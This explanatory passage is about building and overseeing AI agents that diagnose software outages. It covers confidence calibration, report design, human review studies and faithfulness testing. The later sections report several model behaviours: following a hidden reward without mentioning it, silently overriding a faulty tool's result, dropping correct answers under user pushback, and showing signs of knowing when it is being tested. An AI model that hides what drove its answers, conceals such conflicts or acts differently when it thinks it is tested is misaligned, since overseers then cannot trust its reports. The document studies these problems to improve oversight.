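| Method | Access to the model | Cost per diagnosis | Past cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | Prompt only | Almost nothing | None |
| Asking after a search for faults | Prompt only | About double an ordinary review | None |
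| Agreement between runs | Prompt only | One full investigation per run | None |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model or a stand-in | Very low | None |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | Prompt only | $0.04 to $0.07 in King and colleagues' tests | None |
| Comparison with past incidents | Prompt only | Many short model calls | Thousands, with written causes |
| Training with a calibration reward | Full control of the model | Low once trained | Many tasks with known outcomes |

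With a closed model and no records, scoring each link separately looks like the best starting point. It is cheap compared with the investigation, which cost $0.15 to $1.06 per run in the same tests, and a person can inspect the parts. Rerunning the investigation, preferably with a different agent design, makes more sense when a wrong repair would be expensive. Training is an option mostly for companies that build their own agents. Both studies of training used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the gain for a much larger model is unclear.

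Companies with too few past incidents can create new ones by injecting faults into a test system, as the benchmark builders do, but the resulting figures may not apply to natural faults.

### Recalibrating on past cases

Once a company has a record of diagnoses and outcomes, it can correct the agent's confidence figures without changing the agent. The simplest correction replaces each stated figure with the share of diagnoses at that figure that proved right. In the worked example, 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.7 becomes 0.6. Calibration error on those 100 cases falls from 0.13 to 0, but it will be higher on new cases because the correction also fits the chance variation in the record.

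Temperature scaling is less prone to this because it estimates only one number. It converts a confidence c to log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts back:

new log-odds = log(c / (1 − c)) / T

Setting T = 2.6 changes a stated 0.9 to 0.70 and 0.7 to 0.58, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. These corrected figures fit the record almost perfectly. Platt scaling, the correction that Kaddour and colleagues used, also estimates a constant to add to the log-odds, so it can shift every figure up or down.

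Recalibration can greatly reduce an overconfident agent's calibration error. When King and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the confidence figures they got by simply asking, calibration error on the office tasks fell from 0.49 to 0.16. The graphs still had a lower error after the same scaling, at 0.07, but the gap had shrunk from 0.36 to 0.09. Scaling didn't change either method's AUROC, because it keeps the figures in the same order. If an agent gives its right and wrong diagnoses the same confidence, scaling won't separate them.

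A correction also stops working when new cases differ from the ones that produced it. King and colleagues chose their temperatures using office tasks and synthetic programming problems. On the real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, scaling made calibration slightly worse for the graphs, from 0.09 to 0.13, and much worse for the token probabilities, from 0.10 to 0.22. A new model version, a redesigned prompt or a move to a different cloud provider could also make the correction fail for the shop's agent. After any such change, the company should keep comparing stated figures with outcomes, and should treat the numbers as uncorrected until it has enough new cases. Twenty would be too few to reliably show a drop from 70% right to 50%.

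The record can be incomplete or wrong. Engineers tend to follow up the diagnoses they act on, and they act more often on confident ones, so the record may contain few outcomes for diagnoses reported at 0.5 confidence. Worse, they may mark a diagnosis as right because the repair worked. If the shop had rolled back the release after reading that the payment code was slow, the errors would have stopped and the engineers would have recorded the false explanation as correct. Recalibrating on such a record would make the agent's figures accurate estimates of whether a rollback will work, but engineers would read them as confidence in the explanation.

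## Writing a report that a person can check

An engineer who receives the checkout agent's diagnosis has to decide whether to approve the repair while about 36 checkouts fail every minute. In ten minutes, the engineer can't repeat the investigation but can check three or four pieces of evidence. The report should make it obvious which pieces matter most and where to find them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs alone does not reliably catch its errors. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) write that people need to know what an AI system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or what would have produced a different outcome. The reader of a diagnosis also needs enough evidence to disagree with it.

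### The fields and the reason for each

The report should open with what the agent observed and what it expected, including the time period, the number of cases and where the expectation came from. An engineer who sees only "errors have risen sharply" can't rule out a bad comparison.

The agent then gives the leading cause and lists each link in its causal path separately. "The release caused timeouts" combines at least two claims: that the release changed something, and that the change makes payment calls time out. If the agent writes them on separate lines, an engineer who knows that one is false can point to it.

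The agent should then list the rival causes and the evidence against each. This list shows why the agent blames one cause rather than another, and it lets someone who knows the shop notice if a likely cause is missing. If the agent hasn't checked a rival cause, it can write "not checked".

Each piece of evidence needs a pointer the reader can follow in under a minute, such as a file and line number, or a log with a time range and the query the agent ran. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) includes a similar requirement in a design for air traffic control, where every message between agents carries a confidence score, a source, a timestamp and references to evidence. The pointers should lead to raw data, because agents often misread data and then repeat the mistake in their summaries.

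A report should have a separate field for assumptions the agent did not verify. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people were observed using a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. A line reading "youth price: estimated, not found" might well have alerted the other three.

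The report should give a separate confidence figure for each claim the engineer might act on, because the agent may be 90% sure that the release caused the anomaly but much less sure how.

The agent should also name the results that would make it abandon the diagnosis, because a sceptical reader can check those most quickly. If it can't name any, the explanation probably predicts too little to be useful.

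The last field gives the proposed action and says whether anyone can undo it and how. Hildebrandt's design uses reversibility, severity, time pressure and confidence to choose between informing the controller, recommending an action and preparing one for the controller to confirm. Changing a setting that an engineer can restore in a minute needs less scrutiny than deleting a table.

An agent makes many small choices during an investigation, and a report that listed them all would bury the important ones. For software agents, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) aims to identify the consequential decisions that a user should verify. For a diagnosis, a simple test is to include any assumption that would change the agent's proposed repair if it were false.

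### A complete report on the checkout errors

In this example, the shop has four servers, and the release has reached servers 3 and 4. The labels E1 to E6 refer to the evidence list that follows the report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | 1,080 of 12,000 checkouts failed (9%) between 09:30 and 10:00 today (E1) |
| Expected | About 24 failures (0.2%), the rate for the same kind of failure in the same half hour last week (E1) |
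| Leading cause | This morning's release, which reached server 3 at 08:58 and server 4 at 09:06 |
| Causal path | 1. The release cut the limit on simultaneous payment calls from 50 to 5 per server (E2). 2. Calls wait for a free connection until they time out at 5 seconds (E3). 3. The timeouts make checkouts fail (E4) |
| Rival causes | Slow payment code: it runs as fast as last week (E5). Payment provider: servers 1 and 2 use the same provider and have no timeouts (E6). Database: servers 1 and 2 use the same database; query times not checked. Network fault affecting only servers 3 and 4: not checked |
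| Assumed, not verified | Servers 3 and 4 are running with the limit in the file (the agent lacks permission to read the live value). The provider treats requests from both versions alike. Nobody lowered the limit on purpose; the release notes do not mention it |
| Confidence | The release is the cause, by any path: 0.90. The path above is correct: 0.77. The path is correct and no second cause accounts for a large share of the failures: 0.69. Nobody has yet compared this agent's figures with outcomes |
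| What would change the diagnosis | The live limit on server 3 is 50. Payments on server 3 are slow even with fewer than six in progress. Timeouts continue after the limit goes back up |
| Proposed action | Set the limit to 50 on server 3, watch for ten minutes, then do the same on server 4. No change until the on-call engineer approves |
| Can it be undone? | The setting: yes, in under a minute. Calls already sent to the provider: no, which matters if the provider asked for the lower limit |

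| Evidence | What it shows | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Failure rates today and last week | Checkout dashboard, "failures by half hour" |
| E2 | The limit changed from 50 to 5 | Payment settings file in the release, line 31 |
| E3 | In 200 sampled timeouts, calls spent a median of 4.1 of their 5 seconds waiting for a connection | Payment traces, servers 3 and 4, 09:30 to 10:00 |
| E4 | 1,050 of the 1,080 failed checkouts had a payment timeout | Checkout and payment logs matched by order number; query attached |
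| E5 | The payment code takes as long to run as it did last week | Timing data for server 3, today and last week |
| E6 | All the timeouts are on servers 3 and 4, and they began after each server's update | Payment log grouped by server; release log |

The 0.77 is the product of the three link scores from the previous section, and the 0.69 also allows for a second cause. The gap between 0.90 and 0.77 is the agent's estimate of the chance that the release caused the errors in some other way. An engineer who plans to roll back the whole release can rely on the 0.90, but one who plans to change only the limit needs the 0.77 or the 0.69.

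The quickest useful check is to read the live limit on server 3. If it is 50, the path is wrong. The engineer could also ask whoever wrote the release whether they lowered the limit on purpose, which the agent could not have learned from the logs. If they lowered it because the payment provider had asked the shop to make fewer calls at once, the diagnosis would be right, but the proposed repair would be a mistake.

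### A fluent report with little to check

Here is a poor report on the same errors:

> Checkout is failing because this morning's release introduced slow payment code. After the release, payment calls began to exceed the five-second limit, which sharply increased checkout errors. Log analysis across all servers confirms that the problem occurs only on the new version. I have high confidence in this explanation. I recommend raising the payment time limit to 30 seconds to let slower payments complete and restore normal checkout.

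It is easier to read than the table, and most of what an engineer could quickly confirm is true. There was a release, payment calls are timing out, and only the new version has the problem. But the whole repair depends on the claim that the code is slow, and the agent neither gives a measurement to support that claim nor says where to find one. The confirmed facts fit the connection limit equally well, so confirming them gives the engineer no reason to prefer the agent's explanation.

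The engineer also can't tell how large the "sharp rise" is or what the agent compared it with. The report lists no rival causes, so the engineer can't tell whether the agent considered the settings file and dismissed it or never opened it. "High" might describe the agent's confidence in the release, in the slow code or in the repair, and only the first deserves high confidence. The agent doesn't say what would happen if the repair failed.

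In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that a fluent rationale can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't faithfully describe what the recommendation was based on. They recommend interfaces that keep the links to evidence and let users correct a premise. An engineer could correct a line of the table directly, but would have to separate the paragraph's claims before correcting one.

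### How well people catch errors

Even with a good report, reviewers will miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had an error that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants readily identified the errors that made a check fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that the checks missed.

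They were also usually confident when they missed a silent error, rating their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught the error. A company will therefore learn little about whether its reviewers have missed an error by asking how sure they are.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work better. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the error, so they had some sense of when they had been careless. Across all participants, tasks took 10.8 minutes when the error was caught and 5.8 minutes when it was missed, though some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the code.

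Many participants did check the code, but with generic tests that could not have revealed the error. Others saw evidence of the error and misinterpreted it. This is a strong reason for an agent to list the results that would change its diagnosis. An engineer who tests checkout on server 3 at a quiet moment will see a payment go through and may conclude that the server is fine. The test will be much better if the engineer knows to check what happens with six payments in progress.

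Reviewers who were better at Python also resolved more of the silent errors. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six reviewers were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so the shop should probably send the report to someone who knows the payment system, even if a colleague has used the agent more.

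Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors when the task just before had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, but Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty. People who review a diagnostic agent that is usually right will rarely see it fail, so they will rarely get this reminder to be careful.

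*Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) gives the full results of the road-traffic experiment described earlier. Participants had to decide whether to let more cars onto a motorway from a ramp, let fewer on, or change nothing. They first checked that every window on the screen referred to the same ramp, then used a graph of traffic density and flow to decide. A computer also suggested an answer, and its suggestions were reliable in either 81% or 25% of trials. The analysis covered 19 students, who each made 128 decisions and got no feedback.

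The students judged the computer's reliability fairly well without feedback. They were right in 94% of trials with the more reliable computer and 90% with the less reliable one. But only 3 in every 16 trials with the more reliable computer contained a fault, so if all the students' mistakes fell on those trials, they missed about a third of the faults. According to Baber and colleagues, a common mistake was failing to notice that the computer had misread the graph, especially when the windows also referred to different ramps. An engineer could miss an agent's misreading of a log in the same way, particularly if the log comes from the wrong server.

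In half the trials, the students had to select a reason for their decision and could also see the computer's reason. The median decision time was 9.5 seconds in these trials rather than 6.0, and accuracy did not improve, contrary to Morar's expectation. When the more reliable computer answered first, the median share of correct decisions fell from 100% to 93.75%, or one extra mistake in 16. Some students said afterwards that they had treated the form as a separate task. Engineers who must fill in a justification before approving a repair may likewise neglect the evidence while they attend to the form.

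Neither experiment closely resembles an engineer's work during a real outage. Engineers know their systems better than the participants knew theirs, but they may be reading the report in the middle of the night, when they are tired. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers know little about how people oversee AI at work.

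### Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence and the confidence readers infer from its wording. Participants read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer internally, which participants could not see.

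The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 for the three models tested, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary explanations did not convey it.

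A second experiment with 179 people varied the length of the explanation. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves, and those who saw trivia questions were told not to look anything up, so they could check little of the extra text.

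Does an explanation help more if it makes checking easier? Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's completed work on web research tasks. A flowchart showed the steps the agent took. A text with citations linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions behind the answer and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

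| Summary | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Of the three designs, the specification did best and is closest to the report format above. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Each design had its own three tasks, though, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The specification took longest, and some participants found it hard to follow without the agent's steps. This is one reason to put the causal path near the top of the report, before the assumptions.

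People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this by showing a sensible sequence of steps without the details where a step had gone wrong. The poor checkout report has the same weakness, because "Analysed the logs, compared the servers, found the cause" sounds sensible whatever the agent found in the logs.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. With so few participants, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. People who missed an error with the new interface were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the older display.

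Military researchers had earlier studied how much of an agent's reasoning an operator should see. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed three levels of transparency, covering what the agent perceives, how it reasons, and what it expects to happen. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) varied the level of transparency for people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and measured performance, trust and workload. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) found that transparency improved operators' performance and their trust in the system, but that displaying uncertainty could reduce trust and make the system seem less usable.

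Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. If an agent's diagnosis has a 0.77 chance of being right, an engineer who trusted it completely should trust it less after seeing that number. A company that chose its report format by asking engineers which one they trusted most might end up with the paragraph about slow code.

### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why this rather than that?" and leaves out whatever doesn't bear on the difference. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) develops a way to generate them for agents that store their beliefs, goals and preferences explicitly. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that a colleague was out of the office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The explanation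 of why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's has two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

Winikoff tested these explanations in a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 people, each of whom saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. People who saw contrastive explanations reported median trust of 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for people who saw full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none.

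Participants did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations either. They preferred them in two scenarios, preferred full explanations in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. One explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, and Winikoff suggests that people who had not thought of tossing it found the comparison unhelpful. Similarly, an agent that explains why it blamed the release rather than the database will disappoint an engineer who suspects the payment provider. The agent should cover the other causes the reader is likely to suspect, or let the reader name one.

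The survey measured trust and opinion, and the systems in it behaved properly, so it can't show whether contrastive explanations help people catch mistakes. For the checkout report, the main argument for a contrastive explanation is that it is short. One sentence, "Servers 1 and 2 use the same provider and have no timeouts", gives the main reason to blame the release rather than the provider.

### Numbers or words for confidence

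Steyvers and colleagues also tested explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. For these, readers' estimates were better calibrated than estimates based on the models' ordinary explanations, and they better separated right answers from wrong ones.

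Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can find a better one. An engineer with access to the servers can often do that if the report shows where to look.

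The experiment compared phrases only with each other, not with numbers. Numbers have two advantages in a diagnostic report. A company can compare a stated 0.77 with what happened and correct the agent if it proves overconfident, but to check "fairly sure" it would first have to decide what the phrase means. An engineer can also weigh a number against the consequences of a mistake. However, the two decimal places may make 0.77 look more exact than it is, because it rests on three rough scores.

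A sensible compromise is to give the probability both as a number and in words, such as "0.77, or about three chances in four, that the whole path is correct". The company should fix the wording for each range of numbers in advance. Otherwise an agent might describe 0.77 as "very likely" in one report and "quite possible" in the next, and engineers would react differently to the same probability.

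### Recommending one diagnosis or laying out several

The sample report recommends one diagnosis and explains it. An agent could instead present the evidence for and against several causes and leave the judgement to the engineer. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this approach evaluative AI. For the checkout errors, before anyone had opened the settings file, it might have produced a table like this:

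| Evidence | New release | Payment provider | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment calls are timing out | Against: most bugs would cause other errors | Strongly for | Slightly against |
| Only servers with the new version time out | Strongly for | Strongly against | Against |
| The provider's status page lists no outage | Neutral | Slightly against: the page often lists outages late | Neutral |

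Recommending a single diagnosis can save time. While checkouts are failing, an engineer may not have time to weigh three causes, and one diagnosis with its causal path gives them specific claims to test. A recommendation also makes sense when the agent knows more than the reader, because leaving the judgement to the reader could make decisions worse. The beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught only one silent error in six, and the people who overrode the models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were right slightly less often than the models were on the same questions.

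Laying out the evidence in a table also helps the reader judge which cause fits it best. This is more useful than asking whether a diagnosis is reasonable, as people tend to do when they see only one, because wrong diagnoses are often reasonable too. The table makes it easier for readers to apply what they know. For example, an engineer who remembers that the provider changed its rules last week can see at once which row that affects. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study complained that citations make readers follow the agent's own path to the answer, and another wanted to see the options side by side.

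A third possibility is to hide the recommendation until the engineer has written down their own answer. Morar suggested this for unreliable systems, but the evidence from the road-traffic experiment is inconsistent. *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017) reported that performance depended on whether the person or the computer answered first. In a later thesis describing a version of the same experiment, Morar found that the order made no difference.

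The choice should probably depend on how far ahead the leading cause is. When the agent had seen only the timeouts, its leading cause was the payment provider, at just 0.48. A report recommending action on the provider would have misled the engineer, so the evidence table would have been better. Once the agent had found the settings file and measured the waiting times, a recommendation made more sense, as long as the rival causes stayed in the report.

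With either design, the agent still chooses which causes and which evidence the engineer sees. If it left out the row about server versions, the remaining rows would all be true and point to the provider. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. They want users to be able to challenge a premise and see how the conclusion changes. In the shop, the engineer would be able to add a cause or correct an entry, and the agent would recalculate the probabilities.

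## Testing whether the report matches what drives the agent

An engineer can confirm every entry in the checkout report and still not know why the agent blamed the release. Suppose the alert that started the investigation included a colleague's comment, "probably this morning's release". The agent might have settled on the release when it read the comment, and opened the settings file only to find something that fitted. The colleague was right this time, but if the colleague is wrong next time, the agent may write an equally tidy report in support of the wrong cause. Links to evidence help the engineer judge whether the diagnosis is true, but not whether that evidence influenced the agent's decision.

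### Whether language models represent situations at all

A report can match an agent's situation model only if the agent has one. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) looked for signs of situation models in language models at successive stages of training in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They gave the models short stories in which, for example, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is gone. The models then completed sentences about where the wine was at the start and the end, who had put it in each place, and where David would look for it.

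The best model, Olmo2 13b, learned to report where the wine was before it learned to predict where David would look, and it became better at reporting the location than at making the prediction. One would expect this order if keeping track of facts supports reasoning about beliefs. But the model's answers were inconsistent. It could name Marta as the person who had moved the wine to the fridge, but it also tended to name her when asked who had put it in the garage. When a sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although she had just moved the wine to the fridge herself.

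Olmo2 13b is small by current standards, and today's agents may well do better. But an agent with a similar patchwork could answer several of an engineer's questions correctly without having a single explanation that connects the answers.

Other researchers examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They train small classifiers, called probes, to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether a door is open. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model, as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They tested the probes on positions left out of the probes' training.

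Before the model began to reason about a move, the probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They found its exact location only 35% of the time, but came within one cell 95.5% of the time. The prompt contained a drawing of the grid and stated whether the model held the key, so the probes may partly be recovering text that the model had just read. Their accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

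### Changing a cue

One test of faithfulness is to add a cue that might sway the answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model mentions the cue. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave an odd number. They then added a formula to its standing instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

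Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) cites two 2023 studies in which models that reasoned step by step often rationalised wrong answers when the prompt was biased.

The company could run the checkout agent's investigation several times with the colleague's comment and several times without it. If the comment changes the diagnosis but the reports don't mention it, the reports are leaving out something that drove the agent. The runs without the comment are needed because a model can see a misleading hint and be wrong for some other reason. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) controlled for this in a multiple-choice test where a symbol marked the right option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. They attributed a wrong answer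 to the hint only if removing the hint changed the answer.

The main weakness is that researchers can test only the cues they think of. An agent that mentions a colleague's comment may still leave out the influence of a file name or a half-remembered incident. Results can also depend on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's behaviour in the even-number test as brittle.

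### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

An easier test uses only the agent's text and checks whether the answer contradicts the reasoning. In pilot runs, Chang saw models produce correct reasoning and then an answer that contradicted it. For example, a model might write that a medical claim is confounded because the severity of patients' illness affects both the treatment and the outcome, and then label the claim valid.

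Chang responded by having a second model judge each answer without knowing the right one. The judge checks that all required parts are present, that they don't contradict each other, and that the final label follows from them. If the user has been pressing for a particular answer, the judge also checks that the first model hasn't just adopted the user's view. When an answer fails, the first model tries again, eventually in a more detailed format that makes contradictions easier to spot. A judge like this should catch a checkout report that blames the connection limit but proposes a longer time limit on payment calls.

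Chang acknowledges that wrong but consistent reasoning passes the test. Reasoning that an agent wrote to fit a conclusion it had already reached would pass too. Chang gives no figure for how often reasoning and answers disagree, so it is hard to tell how many errors the test would catch in practice.

People often run an informal version of this test by asking the agent whether it is sure. Chang measured what happens when a user challenges an answer without offering new evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 27%. GPT-5.2 abandoned 13%. Current models may change their answers less often, but if an engineer asks "Are you sure?" and gets a new diagnosis, the question alone may have caused the change.

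### Changing the evidence

Researchers can also use resampling, which means re-running a model from a point in a recorded trajectory, often after editing the trajectory. In the checkout case, someone could edit the recorded settings file so that the limit is still 50, then let the agent continue from there ten times. If the agent still blames a reduced limit, the file did not drive the diagnosis. Contradicting the evidence is a better test than deleting it, because without the file the agent could still infer a limit from the calls waiting for a connection.

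Okcu and colleagues took part of the model's reasoning from one decision, attached it to the prompt from another, and made the model choose immediately among the four possible moves. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made for that prompt.

Adding a single sentence could change the model's choice. When the researchers added a claim that its second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice less than 10% of the time.

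So the text a model has written can strongly influence what it does next. But a model that follows an inserted sentence may not have needed its own sentences to reach its decision. Okcu and colleagues also made the model choose a move at many points in its original reasoning, to see when its preferred move stopped changing. In the median decision, this happened about halfway through. When the model eventually stated its choice, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the reasoning therefore came after the decision, and an agent writes its report even later.

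### Reading activations as text

A probe answers only the question that its designers trained it on. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, gives an open-ended description instead. It consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a passage of text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover h. Developers train the pair to reduce the average squared error:

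error = average of ‖h − reconstruction of h from the text‖²

They report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of text, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers applied the method to an anomaly that a model had left out of its answer. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user never learned that the tool was faulty. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and had relied on that figure. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output,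 supported this account.

Some of the text also referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to mislead anyone.

Editing an NLA's text can test whether what it describes affects the model's behavior. In the even-number experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change of the same kind. A similar edit, meant to change the rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked about half the time.

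NLAs may also help detect the agent that privately treats a company's server as a practice copy. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how likely it was to believe so. The NLA's text referred to testing more often on safety tests than on records of real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This held even when the model's own writing rarely mentioned a test. Of 50 records of real coding work, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests.

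#### Invented content and missing causes

NLAs make many false statements. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased, and proposes a different training method that limits the increase. Reading the input text lets researchers check claims about it, but not claims about the model's reasoning.

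NLAs have another difficulty besides invention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence can identify an internal state without describing what the state does, and that the reconstructor only needs the sentence to identify the state. An NLA might therefore mention the colleague's comment whether or not the comment influenced the diagnosis.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested claims that a feature of a prompt drives a model's behaviour. It edited the feature and checked whether the behaviour changed. Predictors that used NLAs or other activation-based tools did no better than one that read only the transcript. Where the edit did change the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the NLA's text for only 0.6% of the claims.

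Bazzani and Mossing had similar trouble when they used NLAs to tell whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and a better NLA design didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, NLAs are more useful for choosing what to test by resampling than for replacing resampling.

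### The belief-action gap

Even when information about a situation is present in a model, it may not determine what the model does. Okcu and colleagues measure this with what they call the belief-action gap. It compares the action the agent took with the best action available to it, judging both by the agent's own beliefs and preferences:

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

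In the shop example, suppose the agent's activations indicate a probability of 0.8 that the release is at fault and 0.2 that the payment provider is (all values here are invented). Rolling back the release is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 0.80. Switching to a backup provider is worth 0.2 and 0.9 respectively, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. If the agent switches provider, the gap is 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46, which is the expected value it loses by not acting on its own beliefs.

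Being unsure of the cause separately lowers the agent's expected value. If the agent could learn the cause before choosing, its expected value would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, which is 0.18 more than it can get by rolling back now.

In the grid, Okcu and colleagues decoded the agent's beliefs with probes and inferred its preferences from its moves. The average gap was 0.47 when they forced the agent to move before reasoning, and 0.27 after reasoning. But the decoded beliefs were less certain after reasoning, and the probes then identified the exact location only 13% of the time. Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs without giving it a clearer picture of the grid.

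They also asked the model directly about its surroundings. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose that direction. In general, its answers had little to do with changes in its preferred move. That move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases did any of six answers about its current state go from right to wrong or the reverse.

The size of the gap is uncertain because some of it could be error in the researchers' estimate of the agent's preferences. That estimate predicted the agent's move only 45% of the time after reasoning and 29% before, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. The researchers also fitted the preferences separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not on exactly the same scale. The three wall cases don't depend on these estimates, but they are only three cases from one model in one small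 grid.

### Whether confidence controls behaviour

The evidence that confidence affects what models do is stronger. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then asked the same questions again and allowed it to decline. The earlier probabilities were a far better predictor of when it would decline than the difficulty of the question. A rise of 0.1 in confidence made declining about 12 percentage points less likely.

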